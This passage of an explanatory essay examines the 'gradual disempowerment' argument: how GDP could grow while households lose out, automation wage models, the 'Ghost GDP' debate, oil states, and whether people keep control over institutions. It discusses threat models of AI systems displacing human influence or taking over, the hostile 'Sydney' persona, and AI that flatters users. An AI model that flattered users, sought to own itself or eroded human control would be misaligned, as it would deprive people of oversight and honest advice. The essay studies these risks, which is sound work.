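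Most sciences can't check their main results this way. Software could verify every calculation in a biology paper, but it couldn't confirm that the mice used in the experiment existed.

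## Could GDP grow while most people become worse off?

GDP could grow quickly while most people could afford less than before, if companies did most of the buying. A product generally doesn't add much to GDP until somebody buys it, but the buyer doesn't have to be a household. GDP still seems harder to inflate than a scientist's publication count, which includes papers that nobody reads.

### How statisticians add up GDP

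One way to measure GDP is to add up what buyers spend on finished products:

GDP = C + I + G + (X − M)

C is household consumption. I is investment, which includes buildings, machines, software, research, new homes and changes in unsold stock. G is what governments buy, leaving out pensions and other transfers. X is exports and M is imports. Statisticians subtract imports because the other figures already include foreign-made goods.

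They can also add up incomes, since whatever a buyer spends becomes somebody's income. This total consists of workers' pay, owners' income (such as profits, rent and interest) and taxes on production. The two totals should match, but they usually differ a little because they come from different data. In the third quarter of 2026, the spending measure for the United States grew at an annual rate of 4.3% and the income measure at 4.4%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

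Neither method counts what firms buy from one another and use up. If a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells the flour to a baker for $2, and the baker sells the bread for $5, total sales are $8. GDP rises by only $5 because the price of the bread already includes the wheat and flour.

AI-run companies couldn't inflate GDP just by trading with one another. Suppose one company's AI writes market reports for a second company, whose AI uses them to write advertisements for the first. Each bills the other $1 billion. Total sales rise by $2 billion, but each company also has $1 billion of new costs, so GDP doesn't change. GDP rises only if the work ends up in something that a household, a government or a foreign customer buys, or that counts as investment.

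Investment can raise GDP without making people better off. Building a data center adds to GDP, whatever its computers do later. AI-run firms could build data centers to design better chips for the next data centers, and GDP would grow even if no household ever used the results. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) imagine an economy where almost all activity ends up going into AI operations that do nothing for people.

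### Governments that chase growth

China's central government announces a growth target nearly every year, and growth has long counted toward local officials' promotions. In 2017 the governor of Liaoning, a province in the northeast, admitted that officials there had faked fiscal figures for several years.

In a 2022 paper, the economist Luis Martínez looked for misreporting across many countries by comparing official GDP with night-time light recorded by satellites. The same increase in light went with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies. Martínez estimated that autocracies overstate their annual growth by about 35%, so they would report true growth of 3% as about 4%. The gap was wider where governments had more reason to exaggerate.

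Independent statistical agencies make this kind of fraud harder in democracies. But governments can also raise GDP honestly without doing much for their citizens. A new airport adds its construction cost to GDP even if hardly anyone flies from it. If a government wanted faster growth and could help either AI companies build or households spend, it might well pick whichever raised GDP sooner.

### Why growth has usually helped households

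Kulveit and colleagues give two figures to explain why the American economy has mostly served people. Consumer spending is around 70% of GDP, so firms do well by making things people want. The labor share, the part of national income paid to people for work, has been around 60% for over a century, so firms need workers, and workers have money to spend.

The consumption figure still holds up, at about 68% in 2025. The labor share looks much less steady in the official series for American businesses outside farming:

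| Period | Labor share |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 1960 | 66.2% |
| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9% |
| Since 2010 | mostly 54–57% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 52.7% |

The latest figure, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), is the lowest since the series began in 1947. The 2000 figure comes from Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026), and the others come from Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026).

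This series leaves out government and farms, so the gap between its 52.7% and Kulveit and colleagues' 60% doesn't measure a decline. A third measure divides employees' pay and benefits by the income of the whole economy. It was 49.6% in the third quarter, and 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which it was below half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That measure excludes what self-employed people earn. But the 11-point fall in the business series since 2000 compares the same measure over time, and it is hard to reconcile with a stable labor share.

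A smaller share doesn't have to mean lower pay, because

pay per hour = labor share × output per hour

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that output per hour in American businesses grew by 1.5% a year from late 2007 to late 2019 and by 2.3% a year after that. That comes to about 39% in total. Even if the entire fall in the labor share since 2000 had happened after 2007, average hourly pay, adjusted for the prices of what businesses produce, would still have risen by about 15%, because the growth in output per hour would have more than offset the fall in workers' share.

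If GDP doubles, total pay falls only if labor's share of GDP drops by more than half, for example from 60% to below 30%. Nothing close to that has happened in the United States, but AI that could do most jobs might make it possible.

### An economy that doubles while households buy less

The table below is an illustration with invented numbers. Prices and population stay the same, and exports equal imports. Workers spend everything they earn, while the owners of capital pay all the taxes and do all the investing.

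| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Household consumption | 70 | 60 |
| Investment | 20 | 130 |
| Government spending | 10 | 10 |
| **GDP** | **100** | **200** |
| Workers' pay | 60 | 50 |
| Owners' income before tax | 40 | 150 |

The owners' spending on themselves stays at 10. Workers lose a sixth of their income, and the labor share falls from 60% to 25%, but a government that watched only GDP would think the country was doing better than ever.

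Three things have to be true for this to happen. First, most workers must own very little of the capital. If they owned all of it in equal parts, they would also receive the other 150 and would be richer even if they quit their jobs. American workers do own some capital, often through pension funds, but the richest tenth of households hold close to nine-tenths of household-owned stock.

For most people to become worse off, the government must also redistribute very little of the gain. Taking another 10 from the owners and giving it to workers would bring workers back to where they started and cost the owners less than 7% of their income. The country could easily afford this, but its government might not do it, because workers may lose political influence along with their wages.

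The third condition, that the owners reinvest 130 of their 150, is the strangest, because it makes investment 65% of GDP. Even in China, which invests unusually heavily, the figure is only a little over 40%. It is also unclear why anyone would build so much when households are buying less.

Investors might expect households to buy more later, but then the investments will fail unless consumption eventually recovers. Chipmakers might expand because data centers are expanding, and data centers might expand because chip designers need more computing power. That can be profitable as long as everyone keeps expanding. Governments and companies might also be racing for military or commercial power, and care more about staying ahead than about selling to the public. Kulveit and colleagues add that some AI systems might effectively own themselves. Such a system might reinvest everything it earned.

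The doubling of GDP would also overstate the economy's growth, because GDP doesn't subtract the value of equipment that wears out. If the owners had 500 units of computers that lasted five years, 100 of the 130 new units would only replace old ones. Net domestic product, which subtracts this loss, would be 100.

Most people could also become worse off while total consumption rises. Suppose the owners invest 80 instead of 130 and spend 60 on themselves, on things such as large houses and private doctors. Workers still spend 50. GDP is again 200, but household consumption has risen from 70 to 110. Anyone who checked total consumption to see whether growth was helping people would conclude that it was. This seems more plausible than an economy that builds data centers forever, since rich people generally like to spend money. To notice the problem, a government would have to look at what different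 groups of households can buy.

The illustration also leaves out gains that GDP doesn't count. If someone who used to pay an accountant $300 now gets the same advice free from an AI and saves the money, measured consumption falls even though that person is better off. So if AI made enough things free, a fall in household spending from 70 to 60 might overstate the harm, or there might be none. Free AI services would help less with rent and electricity. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI companies could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so that even necessities become unaffordable in an economy that looks rich.

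For example, suppose a worker earns $100 and spends half of it on rent and electricity. The worker's pay then rises by 10%, rent and electricity go up by 40%, and everything else gets 10% cheaper. What the worker used to buy for $100 now costs $70 + $45 = $115, but the worker has only $110. An owner who spent only a tenth of a $100 budget on rent and electricity can now buy the same things as before for $14 + $81 = $95.

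### The "Ghost GDP" scenario

In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published a much more dramatic version of the worry, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. The firm's founder, James van Geelen, and the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah wrote it as a memo from June 2028. The preface describes it as "a scenario, not a prediction".

In the scenario, companies replace white-collar workers with AI and make record profits. The workers who lose their jobs spend less, sales fall, and companies cut costs by using still more AI. As Lichtenberg recounts in *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction* (2026), unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' share prices, drops 38% from its peak. Homeowners who used to have safe, well-paid jobs struggle to pay their mortgages. By the essay's figures, white-collar workers hold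 about half of American jobs but account for about three-quarters of discretionary spending, so the economy suffers badly when they spend less.

The essay calls AI's output in this world "Ghost GDP", which appears in the national accounts "but never circulates through the real economy" (quoted in Brady's *The viral ‘Ghost GDP’ essay predicting a devastating AI doom loop* (2026)). The phrase doesn't fit the way GDP works, because output in the accounts always has a matching income. If a data center's owner earns $1 billion more and laid-off workers earn $1 billion less, the owner can spend the money, invest it or leave it idle. If the owner spends or invests it, somebody else receives it, so it circulates. If too many owners leave it idle, sales drop and GDP soon drops too.

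Frank Flight, a strategist at the trading firm Citadel Securities, made a similar objection, which Lichtenberg reports in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026). Flight argued that the scenario requires wages to collapse and the owners of capital to spend none of their gains. He argued that companies would reinvest profits or pay them out, and governments would tax some of them. Cheaper production would also lower prices, so people could buy more with the same income.

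This is a good answer to the claim that AI must cause a recession. It doesn't answer the worry that most people could lose out. In the illustration above, the owners spend or invest every cent, and their investment keeps GDP growing while workers' pay falls. A crash like Citrini's would at least show up in GDP, and a government would be under enormous pressure to respond.

Flight also argued that replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing power than companies use now, which would push up its price, and that companies would stop replacing people once the computing cost more than a worker. That would protect jobs but not necessarily pay, since workers could keep their jobs by accepting less than the price of the computing. He also noted that job postings for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier, which was evidence that a collapse had not already begun.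 But that figure is from early 2026, and AI has improved a lot since then.

The economist Tyler Cowen also criticized the essay, but the investor Paul Kedrosky suggested a slower precedent, which the economic historian Robert Allen named the Engels' pause after Friedrich Engels. Allen estimated in 2009 that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Wages caught up later in the century, but a worker who started in a cotton mill in 1800 probably died before then. Allen has also said that a similar pause began in the United States and Britain in the early 1970s, long before AI could have caused it.

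### What happens to pay when machines can do every job?

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, models how full automation would affect wages. It treats work as a large collection of tasks of varying complexity. Machines gradually become able to do more complex tasks, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives when they can do everything people can. Automation lowers wages by crowding workers into the tasks that remain, but adding more machines raises wages by making those tasks more valuable, so the outcome depends on which happens faster.

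We can see both effects in a simplified model. Let a be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the number of machines and L the number of workers. Any machine does as much as one worker on a task it can do, and all tasks matter equally. Then

output = (K/a)^a × (L/(1 − a))^(1 − a)

wage = (1 − a) × output / L

K/a is how many machines there are for the automated tasks, and L/(1 − a) is how many workers there are for the rest. These formulas hold while machines are plentiful enough that nobody uses a worker where a machine would do. Once machines can do every task, workers and machines are interchangeable, so output is simply K + L and each worker earns what a machine earns, which is 1. With one worker, the model gives:

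| Tasks machines can do | Machines | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4 | 3.41 | 2.05 | 60% |
| 70% | 4 | 4.86 | 1.46 | 30% |
| 70% | 16 | 12.83 | 3.85 | 30% |
| 100% | 16 | 17.00 | 1.00 | 6% |
| 100% | 100 | 101.00 | 1.00 | 1% |

When automation spreads from 40% to 70% of tasks and the number of machines stays the same, output rises by 42% and the wage falls by 29%. Building more machines then lifts the wage to almost twice its original level, even though labor's share of output is half what it was. But when machines take over the last tasks, the wage drops to 1 and stays there, however many more machines the economy builds.

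So wages can rise for years under automation and still collapse at the end. Rising wages over the next decade won't show that full automation would be good for workers. Korinek and Suh find that wages may rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines. But if human work can only get so complex, wages collapse once machines can do all of it, and they may fall earlier if automation outpaces investment.

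If AI also speeds up research, better technology can raise everyone's earnings. In the simplified model, a discovery that made both workers and machines ten times as productive would raise the final wage from 1 to 10, well above its starting level, although any worker would still be easy to replace. But scarce resources such as land leave workers worse off, because the gains from growth go increasingly to the owners of those resources.

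Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) also considers an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Output eventually grows in line with computing power, the labor share approaches zero, and a person's wage approaches the value of the computing power needed to do the same job. This is the same limit as Flight's, applied to long-run wages. The wage could be comfortable if that computing power had other valuable uses, or tiny if replacing a person took very little of it.

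We can't tell much from these models about who ends up poor, because wages are only one source of income. In the fourth row of the table, the machines earn 16 and the worker earns 1. A worker who owned all the machines would have 17, more than eight times the original wage. The simplified model also leaves out the fact that people sometimes care whether a person or a machine does the work. Fans pay to see a particular singer, and many patients would presumably pay extra for a human nurse. If people kept spending a good part of their income this way, wages in those jobs could rise with everyone else's income, and the labor share wouldn't fall to zero.

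Previous technologies also left people plenty to do. Farming once employed more than a third of Americans and now employs very few, and most of the farm workers' descendants found better-paid work. Kulveit and colleagues reply that each of those technologies automated a narrow set of tasks, while AI may also do the new jobs displaced workers would move into. The history of farming is reassuring only as long as people remain better than machines at something others will pay for.

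Some economists expect AI to have a much smaller effect on growth. Wachter and Wachter cite Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labor and capital) by only about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. If that were right, AI wouldn't double GDP any time soon or make wages collapse. But Acemoglu made the estimate when AI could do far less than it can now, and he had to assume how many tasks AI would take over, which is the main thing in dispute.

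### Are growth and living standards coming apart yet?

In 2026, U.S. profits have grown much faster than pay, but average pay and household consumption are still growing. In the third quarter, output per hour in businesses outside farming rose 2.4% from a year earlier, while hourly pay after inflation rose only 0.7%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Profits per unit of output at corporations outside finance were up 18.7%.

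AI probably isn't the main cause of the fall in the labor share so far. Most of the fall since 2000 had happened by the early 2010s, before language models were useful at work. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, attributes recent productivity gains mainly to older kinds of automation, cost-cutting and capital spending (Roytburg, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, 2026). But he expects AI to concentrate income further, and doesn't think the labor share will necessarily stop falling at 50%.

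AI's effect on investment is much clearer. In the third quarter, business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7%, investment in information processing equipment at 37.4%, and consumer spending at 3.8%, according to the first official estimates (Wiseman, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, 2026). Investment is growing faster than consumption, as in the illustration, but consumption is rising rather than falling.

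The investment figures also make AI's direct contribution to GDP look larger than it is. When an American company buys a $1 million server from abroad, investment and imports both rise by $1 million. Statisticians subtract imports, so the purchase adds nothing to American GDP. Roytburg reports that net imports of the large computers used for AI reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, compared with about $50 billion a year through 2023. Spending on the buildings, wiring and domestic software does add to GDP.

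The economist Dean Baker argues in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026) that AI explains most of the growth, including much of the consumption. He attributes almost all investment growth to AI and says rising share prices are driving consumer spending, so most people aren't seeing the benefit. If he is right, the economy already looks a little like the version of the illustration in which owners do more of the spending. An economist at the bank BNP Paribas was less sure, and said AI was "not the only thing driving economic growth" (quoted in Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026)).

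Early signs also suggest that AI companies are competing with households for resources. Baker reports that some businesses can't find construction workers because of the data center boom, and that prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1%. Investment in housing fell at a rate of 3.3%, which Rainey blames on data centers and Wiseman blames on high mortgage rates. Both could be right, since some economists think borrowing by AI companies has pushed up interest rates. Baker doubts that it has, and adds that deportations have also made construction workers harder to find.

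Average pay can also hide losses among some groups. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far and had added some jobs, Reuters reports in *Fed's Barr* (2026). But he saw signs that it was starting to replace people in some sectors, especially younger workers with little experience. Someone who can't find a first job doesn't lower average hourly pay, because the average includes only people who are working. If AI mostly replaces beginners on low wages, average pay could even rise.

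## What happens to institutions that no longer need people?

People who lose their jobs to AI lose their pay, and may also lose some of their influence. A company has to take a strike seriously when it can't run without the strikers, and a government has to be careful with the people who pay most of its taxes. If AI did the work and brought in the revenue, both would have less reason to care what people want.

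Kulveit and colleagues develop this thought into their argument for gradual disempowerment. It doesn't require AI systems to plot against anyone or to improve suddenly. It has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states have a fair degree of societal alignment, meaning that they mostly produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. They stay aligned partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't function without human work and thought.
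3. As AI replaces that work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where these systems already reward conduct that harms people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The economy, culture and the state affect one another, so trouble in one can spread to the others.
6. If all three stop serving people, people may become unable to command resources or influence what happens, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

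People can deliberately control institutions partly because institutions depend on them. A boycott hurts a company because its customers have money, and most of them earn that money by working. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook this dependence because no society has ever run without human work.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, discussed the argument with Rob Wiblin in August 2025 on the podcast of the career advice organization 80,000 Hours. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. But plantation owners needed the people they enslaved and still treated them horribly. People gain leverage when they can refuse to supply what others need, and slaveholders used violence to keep enslaved people from refusing.

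Retired people do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions. This is because retirees vote, and because workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves. So a group can do well without being useful to employers, at least while it lives among people who are. Nobody knows whether votes alone would protect people if employers needed hardly any of them.

### Dependence and proxies are separate problems

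The claim about dependence in step 3 could be true even if the claim about bad incentives in step 4 were false. A government that could measure its citizens' welfare perfectly might still neglect them if their suffering had no consequences for it. Conversely, the Kenyan news site relied entirely on human writers and readers, but pay by the click still drew its writers away from local news.

Evidence for one claim therefore does little to support the other. The experiments with reward models, for example, can't show how a government would treat people it didn't need. The remedies also differ, because a better measure helps an institution that is trying to serve people but misjudging how, and won't make an indifferent institution care about them.

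The problems are worse in combination. Somebody has to notice that a measure has failed and have enough power to get it changed.

### Harmful ideas used to need living hosts

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a competition among ideas and practices for human adopters. Recipes and currencies spread because they are useful. Other ideas spread by exploiting people's fears and weaknesses, but an idea that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, or with their community when that community loses out to its neighbors.

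A simple model illustrates this limit. Suppose each member of a sect recruits b people a year and stays active for L years. The sect grows only if b × L is more than 1. If its demands burn members out after four years, and each recruits one person every five years, b × L is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, and the sect shrinks until it is gone.

Now suppose software also recruits a people a year, however many members the sect has. Membership settles at

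N = a / (1/L − b)

With 1,000 recruits a year from software, the sect holds steady at 1,000 / (0.25 − 0.2), or 20,000 members. It loses 5,000 members to burnout every year and replaces them all, so it can continue indefinitely.

The old limit on harmful ideas, that they died out with the communities they destroyed, mainly stopped ideas that did serious damage quickly. Tobacco usually kills smokers after they have had decades to pass on the habit, so smoking could spread for centuries. People have had to notice other harms and act to reduce them, as they eventually did with smoking.

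Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to test new messages and ideologies much faster than people can develop cultural "antibodies" against harmful ones, such as the suspicion most people now have of spam. AI may also favor ideas that AI systems can easily reproduce, whether or not those ideas benefit people.

Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behavior in models from other companies. They acknowledge that the harm was small. The example is also weak evidence for a culture that no longer needs people, because people did most of the spreading and AI companies responded by training the behavior out.

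A more troubling possibility is that people wouldn't object. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that cultural disempowerment hides itself, because people whose values have shifted simply want different things, whereas people who can't find work know that something is wrong. This is hard to rule out or test, since nearly every generation has values that would have dismayed an earlier one. To tell capture from ordinary change, we would need evidence beyond the change itself, such as whether people still endorse their new values after hearing the best case against them. So far, people do seem to notice AI in their culture. For example, most respondents to Deezer's survey wanted labels on AI music.

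### Taxes, soldiers and compliance

Governments have needed their citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and obey most laws without constant force. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this reliance pushed states to become more responsive. A state that needed skilled workers had a reason to build schools, and one that needed a motivated army had a reason to extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues also credit investment in education with helping to turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within two generations.

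This invented example shows how a government's incentives could change. A government collects $100, of which $80 depends on people's work. Its officials are considering a crackdown on protests, with curfews and internet shutdowns that would make everyone a tenth less productive.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue that depends on people's work | $80 | $10 |
| Revenue from AI companies | – | $190 |
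| Other revenue | $20 | – |
| Cost of the crackdown | $8 | $1 |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 8% | 0.5% |

If the officials would give up 3% of revenue to end the protests, they tolerate the protests before AI and crack down afterward, even though their attitude to protesters hasn't changed. In a democracy they would also have to worry about the next election, which the table leaves out.

Even a dictator needs people to carry out a crackdown. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, especially if their relatives might be in it, and clerks can deliberately lose files. Automated weapons and surveillance would remove many of these chances to refuse. AI could also draft and interpret laws so complicated that citizens would need AI to understand them.

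Duvenaud adds that unemployment might make governments more afraid of their citizens. People without jobs would have time to protest every day, and those living on a state income could increase it only by persuading the government to pay them more. He thinks a state might restrict civil liberties because it couldn't function with 30% or 40% of its people agitating full-time. Wiblin sees a tension in saying that people would lose political power because they had become such effective activists. Both can be true if protest frightens a government without costing it much revenue, but a frightened government might also make concessions.

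Competition with other countries adds to this pressure. A country that keeps people in charge of its army and administration could fall behind one that hands more decisions to AI, and its leaders might then reluctantly give up that safeguard.

### How failure in one place weakens the others

We would normally expect the economy, culture and the state to correct one another. If AI takes people's wages, for example, the government can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this moves the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens would depend on the government for income when it no longer depended on their taxes, so leverage would shift from citizens to the state.

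Other fixes have similar drawbacks. A government that can keep harmful AI content out of the culture can also control what people say about the government. If voters have more direct control over the state, manipulating them through culture has more effect on what the state does. Companies can also use money to weaken the institutions that are supposed to restrain them, as tobacco companies did for decades by lobbying governments and advertising to the public.

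But tobacco also shows that correction can work. Scientists established the harm, public opinion turned, governments restricted sales and advertising, and smoking fell steeply in many countries. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes, asks why three systems that start out serving people wouldn't keep one another serving them. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied in the comments that the feedback could easily run in either direction. That seems right, so the links between the systems can explain why a decline would be harder to stop, but not what would start it.

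### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In relative disempowerment, people may be as rich as before or richer, but they control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms, even though the economy is wealthy.

Suppose people receive all of an economy's income, and then their total income doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold. They can buy twice as much as before, but they now receive only 2% of the income, and others decide what happens to the rest. Kulveit and colleagues would count this as an enormous loss even if nobody's life got worse, because humanity would no longer be directing its own future. Many people might accept that loss in exchange for twice the income.

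They compare relative disempowerment in culture to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America. Many Indigenous artists have better tools and reach larger audiences than before, but their cultures have little influence over the states they live in. The comparison leaves out the conquest and the great deal of killing that helped put Indigenous peoples in that position.

Duvenaud expects a long comfortable period before any absolute disempowerment, in which services become cheap and people enjoy their luxury apartments while the machine economy keeps doubling. When land or energy runs short, a government might come to see a family's acre as "criminally decadent", because the same resources could run millions of virtual beings that it considered more deserving.

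In an economy 1,000 times the size of today's, giving everyone ten times their current income would take only 1% of output. People would therefore go hungry only if whoever controlled the rest refused to spare that 1%. Land is harder to provide, since a larger economy doesn't have more of it, but people could live well on a small part of the Earth's surface. The danger in this scenario is mainly political, so a lot depends on whether people keep their leverage during the comfortable period.

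### Do oil states show what would happen?

States funded by oil are the closest existing example of governments that don't need their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states because they are funded by rents, which here means income from selling a natural resource. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such a state can ignore most of its citizens and use its oil income to keep the army and the elite loyal.

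Several Gulf monarchies fit part of this description. Their citizens pay no personal income tax and have little say in government, but many get public-sector jobs, free health care and subsidized housing. Their disempowerment looks more relative than absolute. Foreign workers do much of the work in these countries and often have far worse lives than the citizens, which is another reason to doubt that being useful is enough.

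Researchers disagree about whether oil itself makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that rising resource income hadn't made them more authoritarian. In 2014, Jørgen Andersen and Ross argued that oil began to hold back democracy only in the 1970s, when governments took control of revenue that had mostly gone to foreign companies. If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a lot for democracy who collects the income from AI.

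Norway was a stable democracy long before it found oil, and it has remained one while saving much of the oil money in a public fund. This suggests that strong institutions can survive large revenues that don't come from citizens' work. But Norway still taxes its citizens heavily and needs them as nurses, soldiers and tax inspectors. A government can use oil money to pay police officers, but AI might replace them. The oil states are therefore moderate evidence that revenue affects how governments behave, but we can learn little from them about a government that needs nobody at all.

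### Would owners and voters stay in control?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that wages may disappear but denies that all people would lose power, because AI systems would have owners. If the systems earned no wages, all income would go to the people who owned capital. If they did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. People could also have AI invest their money, so they wouldn't need to outthink the machines.

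Kulveit replied that property is secure only as long as a state enforces it. One of his co-authors added that people who can work will survive losing their savings, but pensioners who lose their pensions may starve. The co-author also pointed out that most Americans and Canadians at the time had no legal way to invest in the leading AI companies. But others in the discussion noted that such laws would hold back AI systems at least as much as people. They would mostly benefit the few people who could invest.

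Kulveit also doubted that holding formal power would still mean having real power. British tax officials still collect revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much they collect or how it is spent. A commenter objected that British kings had been forced to give up power. Charles I was executed, Parliament's supporters drove out James II, and later monarchs knew what could happen to them if they refused. If AI had to take power that way, the takeover would be violent rather than gradual.

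Duvenaud's preferred example is the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but missed out on most of the new wealth. This is a warning to people who own houses and ordinary shares, but less of one to the owners of AI companies, who are in the position of the factory owners.

The debate over culture is similar. According to the critical notes, people with money will decide which culture sells, and others will copy those who visibly flourish. Kulveit replied that culture shapes what customers want in the first place. He gave the example of anonymous accounts that influence what Elon Musk thinks, run by people in India and Pakistan with almost no money. A more hopeful commenter suggested that if content can be only so engaging, groups that favor people might compete well with 1% of the funding, because people would like their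 message more.

On balance, the notes make a strong case that somebody would stay in control if AI did what its owners wanted. Their author guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. But it would make little difference to most people whether they lost their influence to machines or to a few hundred owners and officials.

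### Would AI advisers raise the alarm?

Leaders with truthful and very capable AI advisers would presumably learn that they were about to lose control. According to the notes, the leaders could then agree to stop, since only a few countries and companies lead in AI. They would also face the same choice repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier.

Suppose two countries decide each year whether to keep people in charge of important decisions. If both do, each gains 3. If one hands control to AI and the other doesn't, the first gains 5 and the other gets nothing. If both hand over control, each gains 1. Each country threatens to hand over control for good if the other ever does. Let d be how much a country values next year's gains relative to this year's. If both keep people in charge forever, each country's gains are worth 3/(1 − d). A country that breaks from this gains 5 this year and 1 in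 every later year, which is worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Keeping people in charge is at least as good whenever d is ½ or more, so even fairly impatient governments would cooperate.

The result changes if handing over control first gives a country a permanent lead, which many governments hope to get from AI. Breaking the agreement is then worth 5 every year, compared with 3 for keeping it, so even a patient government does better by breaking it.

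The agreement also needs inspectors. If one country's AI inspects the other's, it could pass on secrets, so both countries might refuse inspections. The notes describe this problem in an attempt to make the best case for a scenario they treat as doubtful. They also describe a hypothetical in which customers choose AI that flatters them, until companies stop offering blunt advice on some subjects.

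Leaders have ignored good advice before. But AI has to be accurate about anything its users can easily check, and according to the notes, this accuracy might carry over to larger questions. Good advice would probably help most with dangers that leaders wanted to avoid. It would help less if they were willing to let AI take over eventually in exchange for a century of wealth and power, a bargain one of Kulveit's co-authors finds easy to imagine.

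Another question in the notes is why AI would stay slightly misaligned for years when people could put millions of AI researchers to work on the problem. Carl Shulman made much the same point about Christiano's scenario. The same co-author answered that safer systems may perform worse, so competitors might not use them even once someone had worked out how to build them.

### Would people accept it?

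A society where millions of people are losing influence is unlikely to stay calm. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that worsens this loss but leaving out feedback that would slow or reverse it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička expects conflict between people who live off the AI industry and people it has pushed aside.

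Warnings about gradual disempowerment might also help prevent it. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a sharp break in society that happens because people expect very advanced AI, possibly before anyone has built it. If enough voters expected gradual disempowerment, they might demand limits that stopped it. Countries would also respond differently. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government controls its companies more tightly.

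This makes a smooth worldwide slide less plausible, but it doesn't show that the people resisting would win. The machine-breakers of 1811 lost to soldiers and the courts. Hollywood's writers won limits on the use of AI because the studios still needed scripts. Resistance may therefore work much better before AI can do most jobs than after. A country that protects its people may set an example for others or fall behind them. Jedlička accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment.

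### How much time is there?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by people and organizations than by what AI can do. Finding drugs faster, for example, doesn't remove the need for clinical trials. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025).

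If they are right, institutions will need people for longer than the most dramatic forecasts suggest, giving people more time to use their leverage. The critical notes go further and suggest leaving much of the work until the problem appears, when people will understand it better and have AI to help. That is reasonable for problems people will still be able to fix later, but riskier here because people may be losing the ability to fix things.

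Slow organizations can also protect people because an official who can delay a decision can usually object to it. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions so that more of AI's benefits reach people, which in medicine might mean replacing parts of drug trials with computer simulations. Many such reforms would save lives, but each one that removes a person from a decision may remove someone who could have refused, so it makes sense to ask which delays are just waste.

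### One researcher's estimate

Duvenaud told Wiblin that he puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70% to 80%. By doom he means a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed, even if people are "not literally dead". The figure includes sudden takeovers as well as gradual disempowerment. He thinks the most likely future is that gradual disempowerment gets partway before an alignment failure or a faster takeover happens.

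Duvenaud's estimate of the chance of doom is his own judgment, not the result of a model or a survey. He calls himself an amateur in the social sciences and says he has no "slam-dunk story" for how people would lose even a small share of the wealth. The estimate also depends heavily on his values. If he thought a future full of thriving, competing machines was good, even without people, he would put the chance at only 5% to 10%.

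## What can be done when a measure has stopped working?

Critics of the gradual disempowerment argument expect people to repair their institutions while they still can. If an institution is optimizing a bad measure, the obvious repair is a better measure. Reach switched from page views to subscribers, but only after its traffic had collapsed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out a rule for changing the measure continually, before it does much damage.

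### Changing the measure over time

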